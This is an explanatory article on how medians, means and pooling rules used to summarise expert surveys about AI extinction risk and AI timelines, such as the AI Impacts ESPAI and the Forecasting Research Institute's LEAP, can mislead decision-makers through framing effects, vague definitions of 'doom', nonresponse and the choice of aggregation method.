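# Whether single-number summaries of expert beliefs about AI risk mislead decisions

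## What the headline numbers about AI risk are

Expert opinion on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually reaches the public, and the officials and funders who act on it, as a single number. For example, AI researchers as a group gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could outdo human workers at every task by 2047. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably permanent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports both figures, which come from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in the autumn of 2023.

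A headline figure such as 5% is a summary statistic, a single number that represents a whole set of answers. The 5% combines answers from researchers who see no danger at all with answers from researchers who think catastrophe is more likely than not. Every summary statistic leaves out information, and for many purposes the loss doesn't matter. It is hard to tell when the missing information would have changed someone's decision, and doing so requires some knowledge of what the numbers measure and how people produce them.

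### Degrees of belief and p(doom)

A percentage attached to a catastrophe that has never happened expresses a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects the event given what that person knows. There is no record to check it against, whereas a weather forecaster can check a 30% chance of rain against thousands of earlier days. Someone whose degree of belief is 5% should be indifferent between a prize that pays out if the event occurs and the same prize if a ball drawn blindly from an urn of 100, five of them red, is red. For human extinction this choice is purely hypothetical, since nobody would be alive to collect the prize. A person's degrees of belief must also be consistent with one another. For instance, their probability of extinction this century cannot exceed their probability of extinction at any time.

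The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, sort probabilities by how a forecaster could defend them to a sceptic. An inductive estimate rests on past cases, as when an insurer prices a driver from the accidents of similar drivers. A deductive estimate rests on a trusted model of how the thing works. Estimates of asteroid strikes can combine the two, because astronomers have counted thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. A subjective estimate has neither basis and rests on the forecaster's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that human extinction from AI has no fitting class of past cases and no reliable theory, so every estimate of it is subjective. They call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

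The classification seems right, but it does not settle whether the numbers are worthless. A government that ignores a danger has also acted on a view of how likely the danger is, and other people can at least dispute a stated percentage.

People who discuss AI safety commonly use "p(doom)" for a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, but the exact definition varies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reserves "catastrophic" for harms that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave room for recovery, and "existential" for those from which humanity could never regain its full potential. Existential harms therefore include both extinction and a permanent loss of human control in which everyone survives. Someone who expects AI to take power but spare the population will report a tiny p(doom) if "doom" means extinction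 and a large one if it includes disempowerment. The main question in the 2023 survey covered both outcomes, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and set no time limit.

### Ten experts and three averages

Suppose ten experts each state a p(doom), and their answers are 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%.

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. With ten experts, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, which here is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of experts, which is 163.6 divided by 10, or about 16.4%. The mode is the most common answer, which is also 5%, because two experts gave it and every other answer appears only once.

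The panel is made up, but its answers closely resemble those in the real survey. The 1,321 researchers who answered the survey's main extinction question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, is about 23 percentage points for both the researchers and the panel. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reexamined the survey data and found that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Some survey respondents answered exactly 0% or 100%, but nobody on the panel does.

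So the same ten people's answers support both the headlines "experts put the risk at 5%" and "experts put the risk at 16%", with no arithmetical mistake in either. Changing a few answers at a time makes it easier to see which changes affect each average.

| Change to the panel | Median | Mean | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 16.4% | 5% |
| The expert at 70% leaves | 5% | 10.4% | 5% |
| The expert at 0.1% moves to one in a million | 5% | 16.4% | 5% |
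| The four highest all move to 6% | 5% | 3.8% | 6% |
| One expert moves from 5% to 20% | 7.5% | 17.9% | 20% |

The median depends on the value in the middle when the answers are ranked, not on how far away the others lie. All four experts who see a serious danger could lower their estimates to as low as 6% without changing the median. This limits the influence of a well-informed minority as much as that of a careless or eccentric answer.

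The mean uses every answer, but high answers affect it far more than low ones. The two highest experts contribute 120 of the 163.6 points, nearly three quarters of the total, and seven of the ten experts give a figure below the mean. An expert who lowered their estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million would move the mean by less than 0.02 percentage points. The mode reflects only the most common answer, and on a small panel one person can move it from 5% to 20%.

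AI researchers' mean is roughly three times their median because their answers are lopsided. The two figures are close when answers spread evenly around the middle. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put an adapted version of the survey question to the self-selected audience of an event at Harvard University, who answered in broad bands. Their median fell in the 40% to 60% band and their mean was 50.5%, so it would hardly matter which of the two a journalist quoted.

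### Timelines as curves

A person's full answer to when AI will reach a given level is a probability distribution over years, which forecasters call a timeline. It is easiest to draw as a cumulative curve, which shows the probability that AI will have reached that level by each year. The curve never falls, because reaching a milestone cannot be undone, and it may level off below 100% if the forecaster thinks AI might never get there.

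The median year is the one in which such a curve reaches 50%, and the mode is the year in which it climbs most. These can be far apart, because arrival cannot happen in the past but can happen very late, which stretches the distribution to the right. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, has published his own curve for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Broad timelines* (Ord, 2026) reports its main features. The mode is 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval, which leaves a 10% probability on either side, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

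"When does Kokotajlo expect it?" thus has at least two defensible one-number answers, and people mix them up. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, criticizes newspapers for comparing the group's old modal year with newer figures based on medians and presenting the difference as a change of mind. The group's forecasts had moved later, but comparing a mode with a median doesn't show by how much.

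Means are even worse summaries of dates. If there is any chance that the milestone never arrives, the mean date is undefined, and even if there isn't, a few enormous answers dominate the mean. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) tabulated researchers' answers when the 2023 survey asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task. The median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. About 85% of the answers were 50 years or less, so the mean is far above what most researchers answered.

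The median is therefore the least bad single date, but Ord doubts that it is good enough. He argues that almost everyone who is told "four years" hears something like three to five. Kokotajlo's curve is much wider than that, with a 10% chance of arrival within one year and another 10% chance of arrival more than 25 years away. It puts 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after that, and 24% on everything later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have about a one-in-three chance of being right.

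### Unsure people and people who disagree

If ten experts all put p(doom) at 50%, their median and mean are both 50%. The same is true if five say 1% and five say 99%. Everyone on the first panel is unsure what will happen, while everyone on the second is nearly certain and half of them are badly wrong. A minister who hears only "50%" cannot tell which panel produced it, yet the sensible next step depends on which it was. With the split panel, it would be worth finding out what one half knows or assumes that the other does not, whereas only new evidence about AI would help the unanimous panel.

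Within-person spread is how uncertain one expert is, as shown by the width of that expert's own distribution. Kokotajlo's 80% interval, for example, is more than two decades wide. Between-person spread is how much experts' answers differ from one another. For a yes-or-no event such as extinction, an expert's percentage already shows how unsure they are about the outcome, with 50% being the most unsure. Some researchers also ask for a range around the percentage, though.

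The 2023 survey shows that individual researchers are very uncertain and that they disagree widely with each other. When asked about the long-run effects of machines that surpass humans, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Grace and colleagues report that even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% put at least a 5% chance on something as bad as extinction. Adamczewski combined the survey's questions about automating all tasks and all occupations, and found that the middle half of researchers put the chance of such automation being feasible by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

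Quoting medians alone can also make experts look more divided than they are. Ord compares the probability curves that the forecasters Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil drew in 2023 for when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, but each curve was broad, and the three overlapped a good deal. The disagreement between "short timelines" and "long timelines" may come partly from people quoting different parts of similar curves.

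The two kinds of spread can move in opposite directions. Kauk put the survey's extinction question to 241 large language models and asked each for a probability and a 90% interval around it. The median probability was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of the models' estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human one. Newer models' estimates were closer together than those of older models, but the upper ends of their intervals were higher. Kauk warns that the answers probably reflect published polls and other training data, and so may suggest a consensus that does not exist among people.

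Both spreads differ from a survey's margin of error. With 1,321 answers and a standard deviation of 23 points, the standard error of the mean is about 0.6 of a point. The survey therefore estimates the average opinion of researchers like those who replied quite precisely, and with enough answers it would do so however much they disagreed. Grace and colleagues make the same point about their timeline results, where the band around the group's curve narrowed between 2022 and 2023 because more people took part, not because their forecasts converged.

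### From a question to its consequences

A headline number starts with someone writing a question and choosing whom to ask. The experts then state their beliefs as figures, a step researchers call elicitation. An analyst pools the figures, combining several people's probabilities into one. For the ten-expert panel, the choice of pooling method alone can make the result 5% or 16.4%. A journalist or a report's summary presents the result as a headline, and an official, a company or a funder considers it to some degree when making a decision. That decision may change the risk itself. If a government funds safety work because of a high estimate, and the work succeeds, the risk falls and the estimate later looks too high because people acted on it.

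An error early in the chain from expert beliefs to a decision can grow or disappear along the way. Reporting 5% when 16% would have been fairer does no damage if the official would have done the same thing with either number. Even a perfectly accurate number may be of little help. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given course of action would change that chance.

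Opinions differ on how to use these numbers. Grace and colleagues concede that AI researchers' forecasts are unreliable but defend them as useful, arguing that everyone has to rely on educated guesses and that these ones belong in a broader set of evidence. Others would keep the numbers but never use them on their own. Sarma and colleagues want planners to treat forecasts as a way of laying out scenarios to prepare for, and Adamczewski asks anyone reporting a timeline to give at least two points on the probability curve. Narayanan and Kapoor would keep extinction probabilities out of public policy altogether, because they think a government that imposes burdens on people owes them more justification than a guess can provide. They do not object to academics studying such forecasts or to companies using them if they find them helpful.

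## How the question and the choice of respondents shape the number

The 5% and 2047 figures both come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The latest published results are from the 2023 wave, so the answers are now three years old. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods still listed them as "coming soon" in June 2026.

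### The survey and its extinction questions

For the 2023 wave, AI Impacts set out to invite everyone who had published the year before at six leading venues for AI research, five conferences and a journal. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team found email addresses for 20,066 authors, about 92% of the total. Some 1,600 of the emails bounced, and 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. After a pilot that offered money to one random group of about a thousand but not to another, the team decided to pay every respondent $50. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that publishing at one of these venues, though it shows knowledge of AI research, doesn't show skill at forecasting.

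The survey software randomly assigned respondents to different versions of a question. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any large difference between their answers must come from the wording. Each respondent saw one of three versions of the extinction question. Nearly everyone also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

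| What respondents put a probability on | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it, at any time | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run effect is "extremely bad", assuming such machines exist | 5% | 9% |

AI Impacts concludes that the median researcher puts the risk at 5% or more however the question is worded. This is a fair reading of the medians, since a 5% chance within a century implies at least a 5% chance with no deadline.

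Other comparisons in the table are harder to explain. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from loss of control can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe from any cause. Yet the group asked about loss of control gave a median twice as high as the group asked about any cause. Each person saw only one version of the question, so the inconsistency is between the groups rather than within any individual's answers. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to picture.

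The mean answer to the "extremely bad" question was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the first question. One would expect it to be higher, because the "extremely bad" question assumes that very capable machines arrive and covers more kinds of disaster. Dividing 100% among five outcomes may have reminded respondents of the other four, and some may not regard disempowerment as extremely bad. The median was 5% for both questions, so an analyst who reports the mean gets a number that depends more on how the question was asked than the median does.

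### Wordings that should make no difference

A framing effect is a change in people's answers caused by wording that should make no difference. The best-known case in ESPAI concerns timelines. AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their 1,714 answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation, and their 774 answers gave a 50% chance by 2116.

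An occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it is 69 years later. Some people think a job involves more than its tasks, in which case part of the gap reflects a real difference in meaning between the two questions. Even so, someone who reads "experts expect human-level AI by 2047" in a newspaper is unlikely to learn which question produced that date, because almost nobody who repeats the date mentions the question.

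The gap is also larger than the changes of opinion that make the news. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the date for occupations 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Both moved in the same direction, which suggests that researchers did come to expect AI sooner. A repeated survey with constant wording is better at showing such a trend than at estimating the date itself. But between the two waves AI Impacts tripled the number of venues it recruited from, so even the trend needs some care.

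The format of a timeline question also affects the answer. AI Impacts gave half of its respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each. It gave the other half three horizons (10, 20 and 40 years) and asked for the probability of arrival by each. Both formats ask for three points on the same curve. If the median person in the first group says the 50% mark is 20 years away, the median person in the second group should put 50% on arrival within 20 years. But people given fixed years report lower probabilities, and so later dates, than people given fixed probabilities. AI Impacts gets its headline year by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaging the curves from both halves, so 2047 is a compromise between two formats that produce different answers. *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* introduces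 Adamczewski's attempt to improve on that analysis.

### Percentages against odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in work related to its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which subject specialists and superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting contests) estimated and debated threats to humanity. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. The median fell to less than one in ten million when the prompt instead listed some unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X".

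That is a drop of nearly six orders of magnitude, with no new information about extinction. If AI researchers' answers shifted as easily, the 5% would mean very little. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely but can't rule it out has few whole percentages to choose from, and may pick 5% because it feels small.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that this explains the researchers' 5%. A person whose real guess was one in a million, and who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Many respondents also gave 10%, 50% or more, and those answers would need explaining too if 5% meant "almost zero". Respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of very capable machines gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of the rest, although one might expect them to be more likely to notice a confusion about small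 numbers. AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one observation of the effect, and that answers given as odds may be no more accurate than percentages.

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the drop can't be attributed to either change alone. Mentioning lightning may pull answers down, just as a percentage scale pushes them up, because few people would rate human extinction as likelier than a freak accident they have just read about. The result shows that many members of the public had no settled number in mind, but not that the tiny number was their true belief.

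The argument about whole numbers seems only partly convincing to both methodological sceptics and defenders, because it covers people who had a definite tiny probability in mind but not people who had only a vague sense of "unlikely", whose answers might still depend on the format. AI Impacts could easily test this by asking a random half of the researchers in a future wave for odds.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

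Sometimes the question is clear enough, but restating the answers causes problems. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). An early question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In November 2025 the institute announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

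The panelists were asked to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI, not how likely each scenario was. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose two panelists are asked what share of the panel will call progress "rapid". Ana thinks there is a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that everyone would choose "rapid", and that otherwise nobody would, so the share she expects on average is 23%. Ben is certain that progress will be middling and that 23% of panelists will still call it rapid. Both can answer 23%, although Ana takes rapid progress seriously and Ben has ruled out progress that most people would call rapid. If Ana reads the question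 as asking for the most likely share, she will answer 0%, though her beliefs haven't changed.

One of the report's authors at first defended the wording. Someone has to judge in 2030 whether "rapid progress" occurred, and using the panel's later vote as the judgment lets the institute reward accurate answers. That is a reasonable design, but it doesn't make the answers probabilities. By early December the institute had corrected its text to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario.

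Critics also objected to the question's options. In the slow scenario, AI can already handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a working day, and can produce songs that listeners rate as highly as a major label's. Critics thought this was ambitious for the slowest option, and worried that calling it "slow" would nudge people towards expecting more. The author replied that "best matching" takes in anything slower, and that some panelists believed the slow scenario had already come true. Both sides have a point, but if the option includes anything slower, someone who expects stagnation and someone who expects steady progress may both choose it, and correcting the summary did not separate them.

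### What "doom" leaves open

Even a question that plainly asks for a probability can leave the event vague. The ESPAI questions cover disempowerment as well as extinction because AI Impacts wanted to include futures in which some people survive but humanity is effectively finished. AI Impacts accepts that this leaves unclear how much of the 5% is for literal extinction. Some respondents commented that they had other outcomes in mind, and AI Impacts suspects that the share for extinction is low. A headline about the "risk of extinction" therefore overstates what researchers said and may also suggest the wrong causes, since a society can lose control of its institutions without anyone being killed.

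The time horizon can matter just as much. A constant risk of 0.1% a year would come to about 1% over a decade and 9.5% over a century, and would approach certainty with no time limit. One forecaster could truthfully give all three answers. The researchers ESPAI surveyed gave similar answers for "within the next 100 years" and for no limit at all, with medians of 5% for both and means of 14.4% and 16.2%. They may believe that nearly all of the danger falls within that period, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

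Questions about p(doom) usually don't specify what governments will do, which is the part of the definition that matters most to a government. Suppose an expert thinks the probability that AI causes a catastrophe is 40% if companies go unregulated and 5% under strict international rules, and expects such rules with a probability of 70%. The expert's overall p(doom) is 0.3 × 40% plus 0.7 × 5%, or 15.5%. A second expert might think the risk is 15.5% whatever anyone does. An official who hears only 15.5% from both can't tell that the first expert thinks strict rules would lower the risk by 35 percentage points and the second thinks they would make no difference.

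*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a related complaint about high estimates. Some people give a high p(doom) because they think the world mostly can't prevent a catastrophe, and others because they think it can but won't. The page warns that if the public mistakes the second group for the first, the estimates could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. That depends on how people respond, since an alarming number could equally well prompt them to act. Either way, the ESPAI questions don't distinguish the two views, because they mention no policy and leave each respondent to guess what it will be.

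### Who declines to answer

ESPAI's critics have argued more about the 85% of invited researchers who never replied than about the wording of the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part, objecting that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. If researchers who reject the premise stay away and worried ones take part, the survey will exaggerate the field's concern.

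A large sample does not correct for nonresponse. Among those who answered, 57.8% gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5%. If all the researchers who didn't reply would have given a probability below 5%, the share among everyone invited would be about 9%. If all of them would have given at least 5%, it would be about 94%. Both extremes are implausible, but narrowing the range requires evidence about the people who didn't reply.

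AI Impacts has some evidence on whether sceptics walked out of its survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the last page, so few left in disgust once they had started. Roughly 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of them were sceptics like Dietterich who would have answered below 5%, adding them back would lower the share answering 5% or more from 57.8% to about 49%, and the median would fall to just under 5%. Even on that harsh assumption, walkouts of this kind can't have turned a negligible figure into a substantial one.

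The organisation's best evidence comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. Only about 10% of all respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about them a little or very little, the median p(doom) was also 5%, so committed campaigners can't be producing the headline figure.

Subtler kinds of selection are harder to exclude. A commenter on *2022 AI expert survey results* asked whether the survey had attracted sympathetic respondents by prominently displaying the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The reply was that there were no data on selection bias and no obvious way to measure it. AI Impacts has since explained that it tried several logos and affiliations in 2022 and got similar response rates with each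 logo. This is mildly reassuring, though different logos could attract people with different views at the same rate.

AI Impacts also compared respondents with non-respondents for its 2023 survey. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply but gave higher risk estimates, so their lower response rate pulls the figure down. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations replied at 69% of the average rate and held much the same views as everyone else. Length of career made more difference. Of respondents with at least 20 years in their field, 48% gave "extremely bad" outcomes a 5% chance or more, so that group's median was slightly below 5%. None of these differences is large enough to overturn the result, but most of the researchers who never opened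 the survey remain unknown.

### The same topic with other respondents

A larger survey of AI researchers seems at first to contradict ESPAI. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes how a team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?" and sorted the open-ended replies by hand. Only 3% named existential risk. AI Impacts objects that the survey had a 4% response rate and that its organisers seem to have excluded a fifth of the completed questionnaires.

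Both findings can be true even if both samples are perfect. A researcher may think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about disinformation, which is already here. ESPAI's respondents fit that description, since 86% of those asked said the spread of false information over the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern. But a minister would get opposite impressions from "Only 3% of researchers worry most about extinction" and "half of researchers see at least a 5% chance of it."

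A different group of respondents can give a number ten times as high. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed a Harvard audience in March 2026 and found a median in the 40% to 60% band, against 5% in ESPAI. The audience had come to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the report's two authors, argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after. The organisers also told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", offered bands where ESPAI let people type any number, and ran their survey more than two years after ESPAI. Nobody can say how much of the gap is due to the respondents and how much to the question.

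After an hour of talk and discussion, the median had risen to the 60% to 80% band. Using the midpoint of each band, the median rose 20 points, while the mean rose only about six. Most of the 89 respondents did not change their estimates, but 29 raised theirs and six lowered theirs, which was enough to move the median into the next band. People who knew little about the subject moved most, with 60% raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Some of the movement may be politeness towards the speaker, although the poll was anonymous. The median therefore depends on when the question is asked as well as on who answers it.

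Selecting respondents by their concern about AI risk seems to matter more than selecting them by profession. In LEAP's first three rounds, the institute made 408 comparisons among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists and found statistically significant differences in 32, or about 8%, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance. The public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of the forecasts compared. In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders in AI safety, who had chosen to work on the problem, gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

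Before comparing two groups' dates, a reader also has to check what each group was told to assume. Suppose a survey asks for the median year of a milestone on the assumption that it is reached this century, and a panelist answers 2050. If that panelist thinks there is a 20% chance that it won't be reached this century, they give only a 40% chance of arrival by 2050, and their unconditional median is later.

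The same caution applies to reports that expert opinion has changed. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In the 2023 ESPAI, about 35% of respondents preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster. The field may have turned against speed, but the two results are not directly comparable. ESPAI asked which pace over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and it did not offer "stop" as an answer. Measuring how many researchers have changed their minds would require putting the same question to researchers recruited in the same way.

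## How many experts' answers are combined into one

Two analysts can publish different numbers from the same survey answers because there is more than one reasonable way to pool them. For a yes-or-no event such as extinction, the analyst combines the experts' percentages into one. For timelines, each expert gives only a few points on a curve, so the analyst has to fill in the rest of each curve before combining them.

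### Three pooling rules

Write p₁, p₂, …, pₙ for the probabilities that n experts give. Analysts mostly choose among three rules:

- Arithmetic mean: (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n.
- Median: the middle answer.
- Geometric mean of odds: O = ⁿ√(o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ), where oᵢ = pᵢ ÷ (1 − pᵢ). The result is in odds, and O ÷ (1 + O) turns it back into a probability.

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Taking the nth root of a product amounts to averaging logarithms, so many forecasters call the third rule "averaging log odds". On the log odds scale, the step from 10% to 1% is about as big as the step from 1% to 0.1%, although it is ten times as big in percentage points.

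The ten-expert panel's answers run from 0.1% to 70%, with a mean of 16.4% and a median of 5%. The ten odds multiply to about 1.9 in ten trillion, and the tenth root of that, their geometric mean, is 0.053, which is a probability of 5.1%. This is close to the median only by coincidence, as changing one answer shows.

| Change to the panel | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
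| None | 16.4% | 5% | 5.1% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | 16.4% | 5% | 2.6% |
| Highest answer rises from 70% to 99.9% | 19.4% | 5% | 8.9% |

When experts' odds are pooled by taking their geometric mean, and one expert in ten lowers their odds of catastrophe by a factor of 1,000 while the others keep theirs the same, the pooled odds roughly halve, because the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2.

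### What an extreme answer is worth

Whether the pooled figure should halve depends on why the expert's answer changed. Someone who goes from one in a thousand to one in a million may have found a very strong reason to think catastrophe won't happen, and the arithmetic mean ignores nearly all of that information. But the expert may just be overconfident, in which case the geometric mean of odds gives a careless answer a lot of influence. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses this second point to argue for the arithmetic mean. Probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so no single answer can move the mean of a large group very far, whereas log odds are unbounded.

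Readers can't tell from the numbers alone which case applies. A commenter on the post imagines ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten, so the mean is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket a bargain. Another commenter replies with an example in which the tenth person is right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine work from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth has looked the sequence up, found it in every variant of the virus that causes Covid-19, and says one in ten. The answers are the same in both examples, but a reader should ignore the tenth person in the lottery example and rely only on the tenth person in the virus example.

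The arithmetic mean is exactly right if one expert has the correct probability, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which expert it is. The geometric mean of odds does better in a commenter's simulation where all the experts watch the same evidence build up but stop at different times. Experts who stop later know more and tend to give more extreme answers, so extreme answers should get extra weight. Commenters also report that both the median and the geometric mean of odds have beaten the arithmetic mean on Metaculus, a website where people forecast real events.

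That record is some evidence, but it comes from questions whose answers people could eventually check. Forecasters on such a site learn when their extreme answers are wrong. Nobody has had such feedback about human extinction, so it is much less clear that the most extreme answers come from the best-informed people.

The geometric mean of odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three experts each divide 100% among three possibilities: AI surpasses people before 2035, between 2035 and 2060, or later or never. Each expert puts 50% on a different possibility and 25% on each of the others. *Average probabilities, not log odds* works through an example with these numbers, in which the geometric mean of odds gives 32.5% for each possibility. The total is about 97%, although one of the three must happen. An analyst can scale the figures up to 100%, but then the chance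 of arrival before 2035 rises to 33.3% only because the survey also asked about the other periods. The arithmetic mean gives 33.3% without scaling.

Sometimes no average of the experts' estimates gives the right answer. If two experts both started at 50%, found separate evidence, and each came down to 25%, their combined evidence supports 10%. If both started at 10% and came up to 25%, it supports 50%. Every rule in the list above would give 25% in both cases, because the rules use only the experts' final estimates.

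### Answers of exactly 0% or 100%

The geometric mean of odds multiplies the experts' odds together, so one answer of 0%, which has odds of zero, would bring the whole panel's pooled figure to 0%, whatever the other nine experts said. An answer of 100% has infinite odds and would bring the pooled figure to 100%. If a group contains both, the result is undefined. ESPAI's extinction answers include both, so nobody can use this method on them without first altering some of them.

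The obvious fix is to replace 0% with a small number, but the pooled figure then depends on the number chosen. If the expert with the lowest estimate on the panel had said 0%, substituting 1% would give a pooled figure of 6.3%, 0.1% would give 5.1%, and one in a million would give 2.6%.

Adamczewski had the same problem with the survey's timelines. For nearly every year, many respondents' fitted curves were so close to 0 or 1 that a computer couldn't distinguish them from 0 or 1. Ordinary computer arithmetic can store a number as small as a billionth of a billionth, but it rounds 1 minus that number to exactly 1, so extreme confidence that AI will have arrived would count for more than equally extreme confidence that it won't. He tried capping the answers, for example by raising those under 10% to 10% and lowering those over 90% to 90%. With caps at about that level, the geometric mean of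 odds roughly matched the arithmetic mean. The same happens with the ten-expert panel, where those caps bring the geometric mean of odds to 16.9%, compared with an arithmetic mean of 16.4% for the original answers.

This shows roughly how much the arithmetic mean discards, since the mean behaves roughly as if nobody could be more than 90% sure of anything. Adamczewski considers that limit too strict for ESPAI, which explicitly asked people for their 10% and 90% points. But he also rejects capping as a way to produce a headline figure, because the result depends so heavily on the cap the analyst chooses.

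### From three points to a curve

The smooth curve that ESPAI's analysts fitted to each person's three points was a gamma distribution. Respondents never saw the curves drawn for them.

A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. The software picked the fit that minimized a loss function, in this case the sum of the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the fitted ones.

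That rule treats an error of five percentage points as equally bad at 50% and at 99%, and Adamczewski found that it badly misrepresented some people's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. That is a difference of only about ten percentage points, but it reduced the chance of a later arrival, or none, from one in ten to one in 5,000. He judges that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He tried a loss function that penalises errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily, and then curves flexible enough to pass through all three points.

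Neither made much difference to the pooled result. Adamczewski says he doesn't fully understand why, but he suspects it is because most of the original fits were acceptable.

### Combining the curves

An analyst who has a curve for each expert can combine the curves in two ways. The first is to combine the experts' probabilities for each year separately. The second is to pick a probability, such as 50%, and combine the years in which the experts' curves reach it.

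Averaging experts' probabilities for a given year can produce a different forecast from averaging the years they give for a given probability. Suppose one expert gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2040, while another gives 10% by 2040 and 50% by 2080. Averaging their probabilities for 2040 gives 50%, so the pooled curve reaches 50% in 2040. Averaging the years in which they reach 50% gives 2055.

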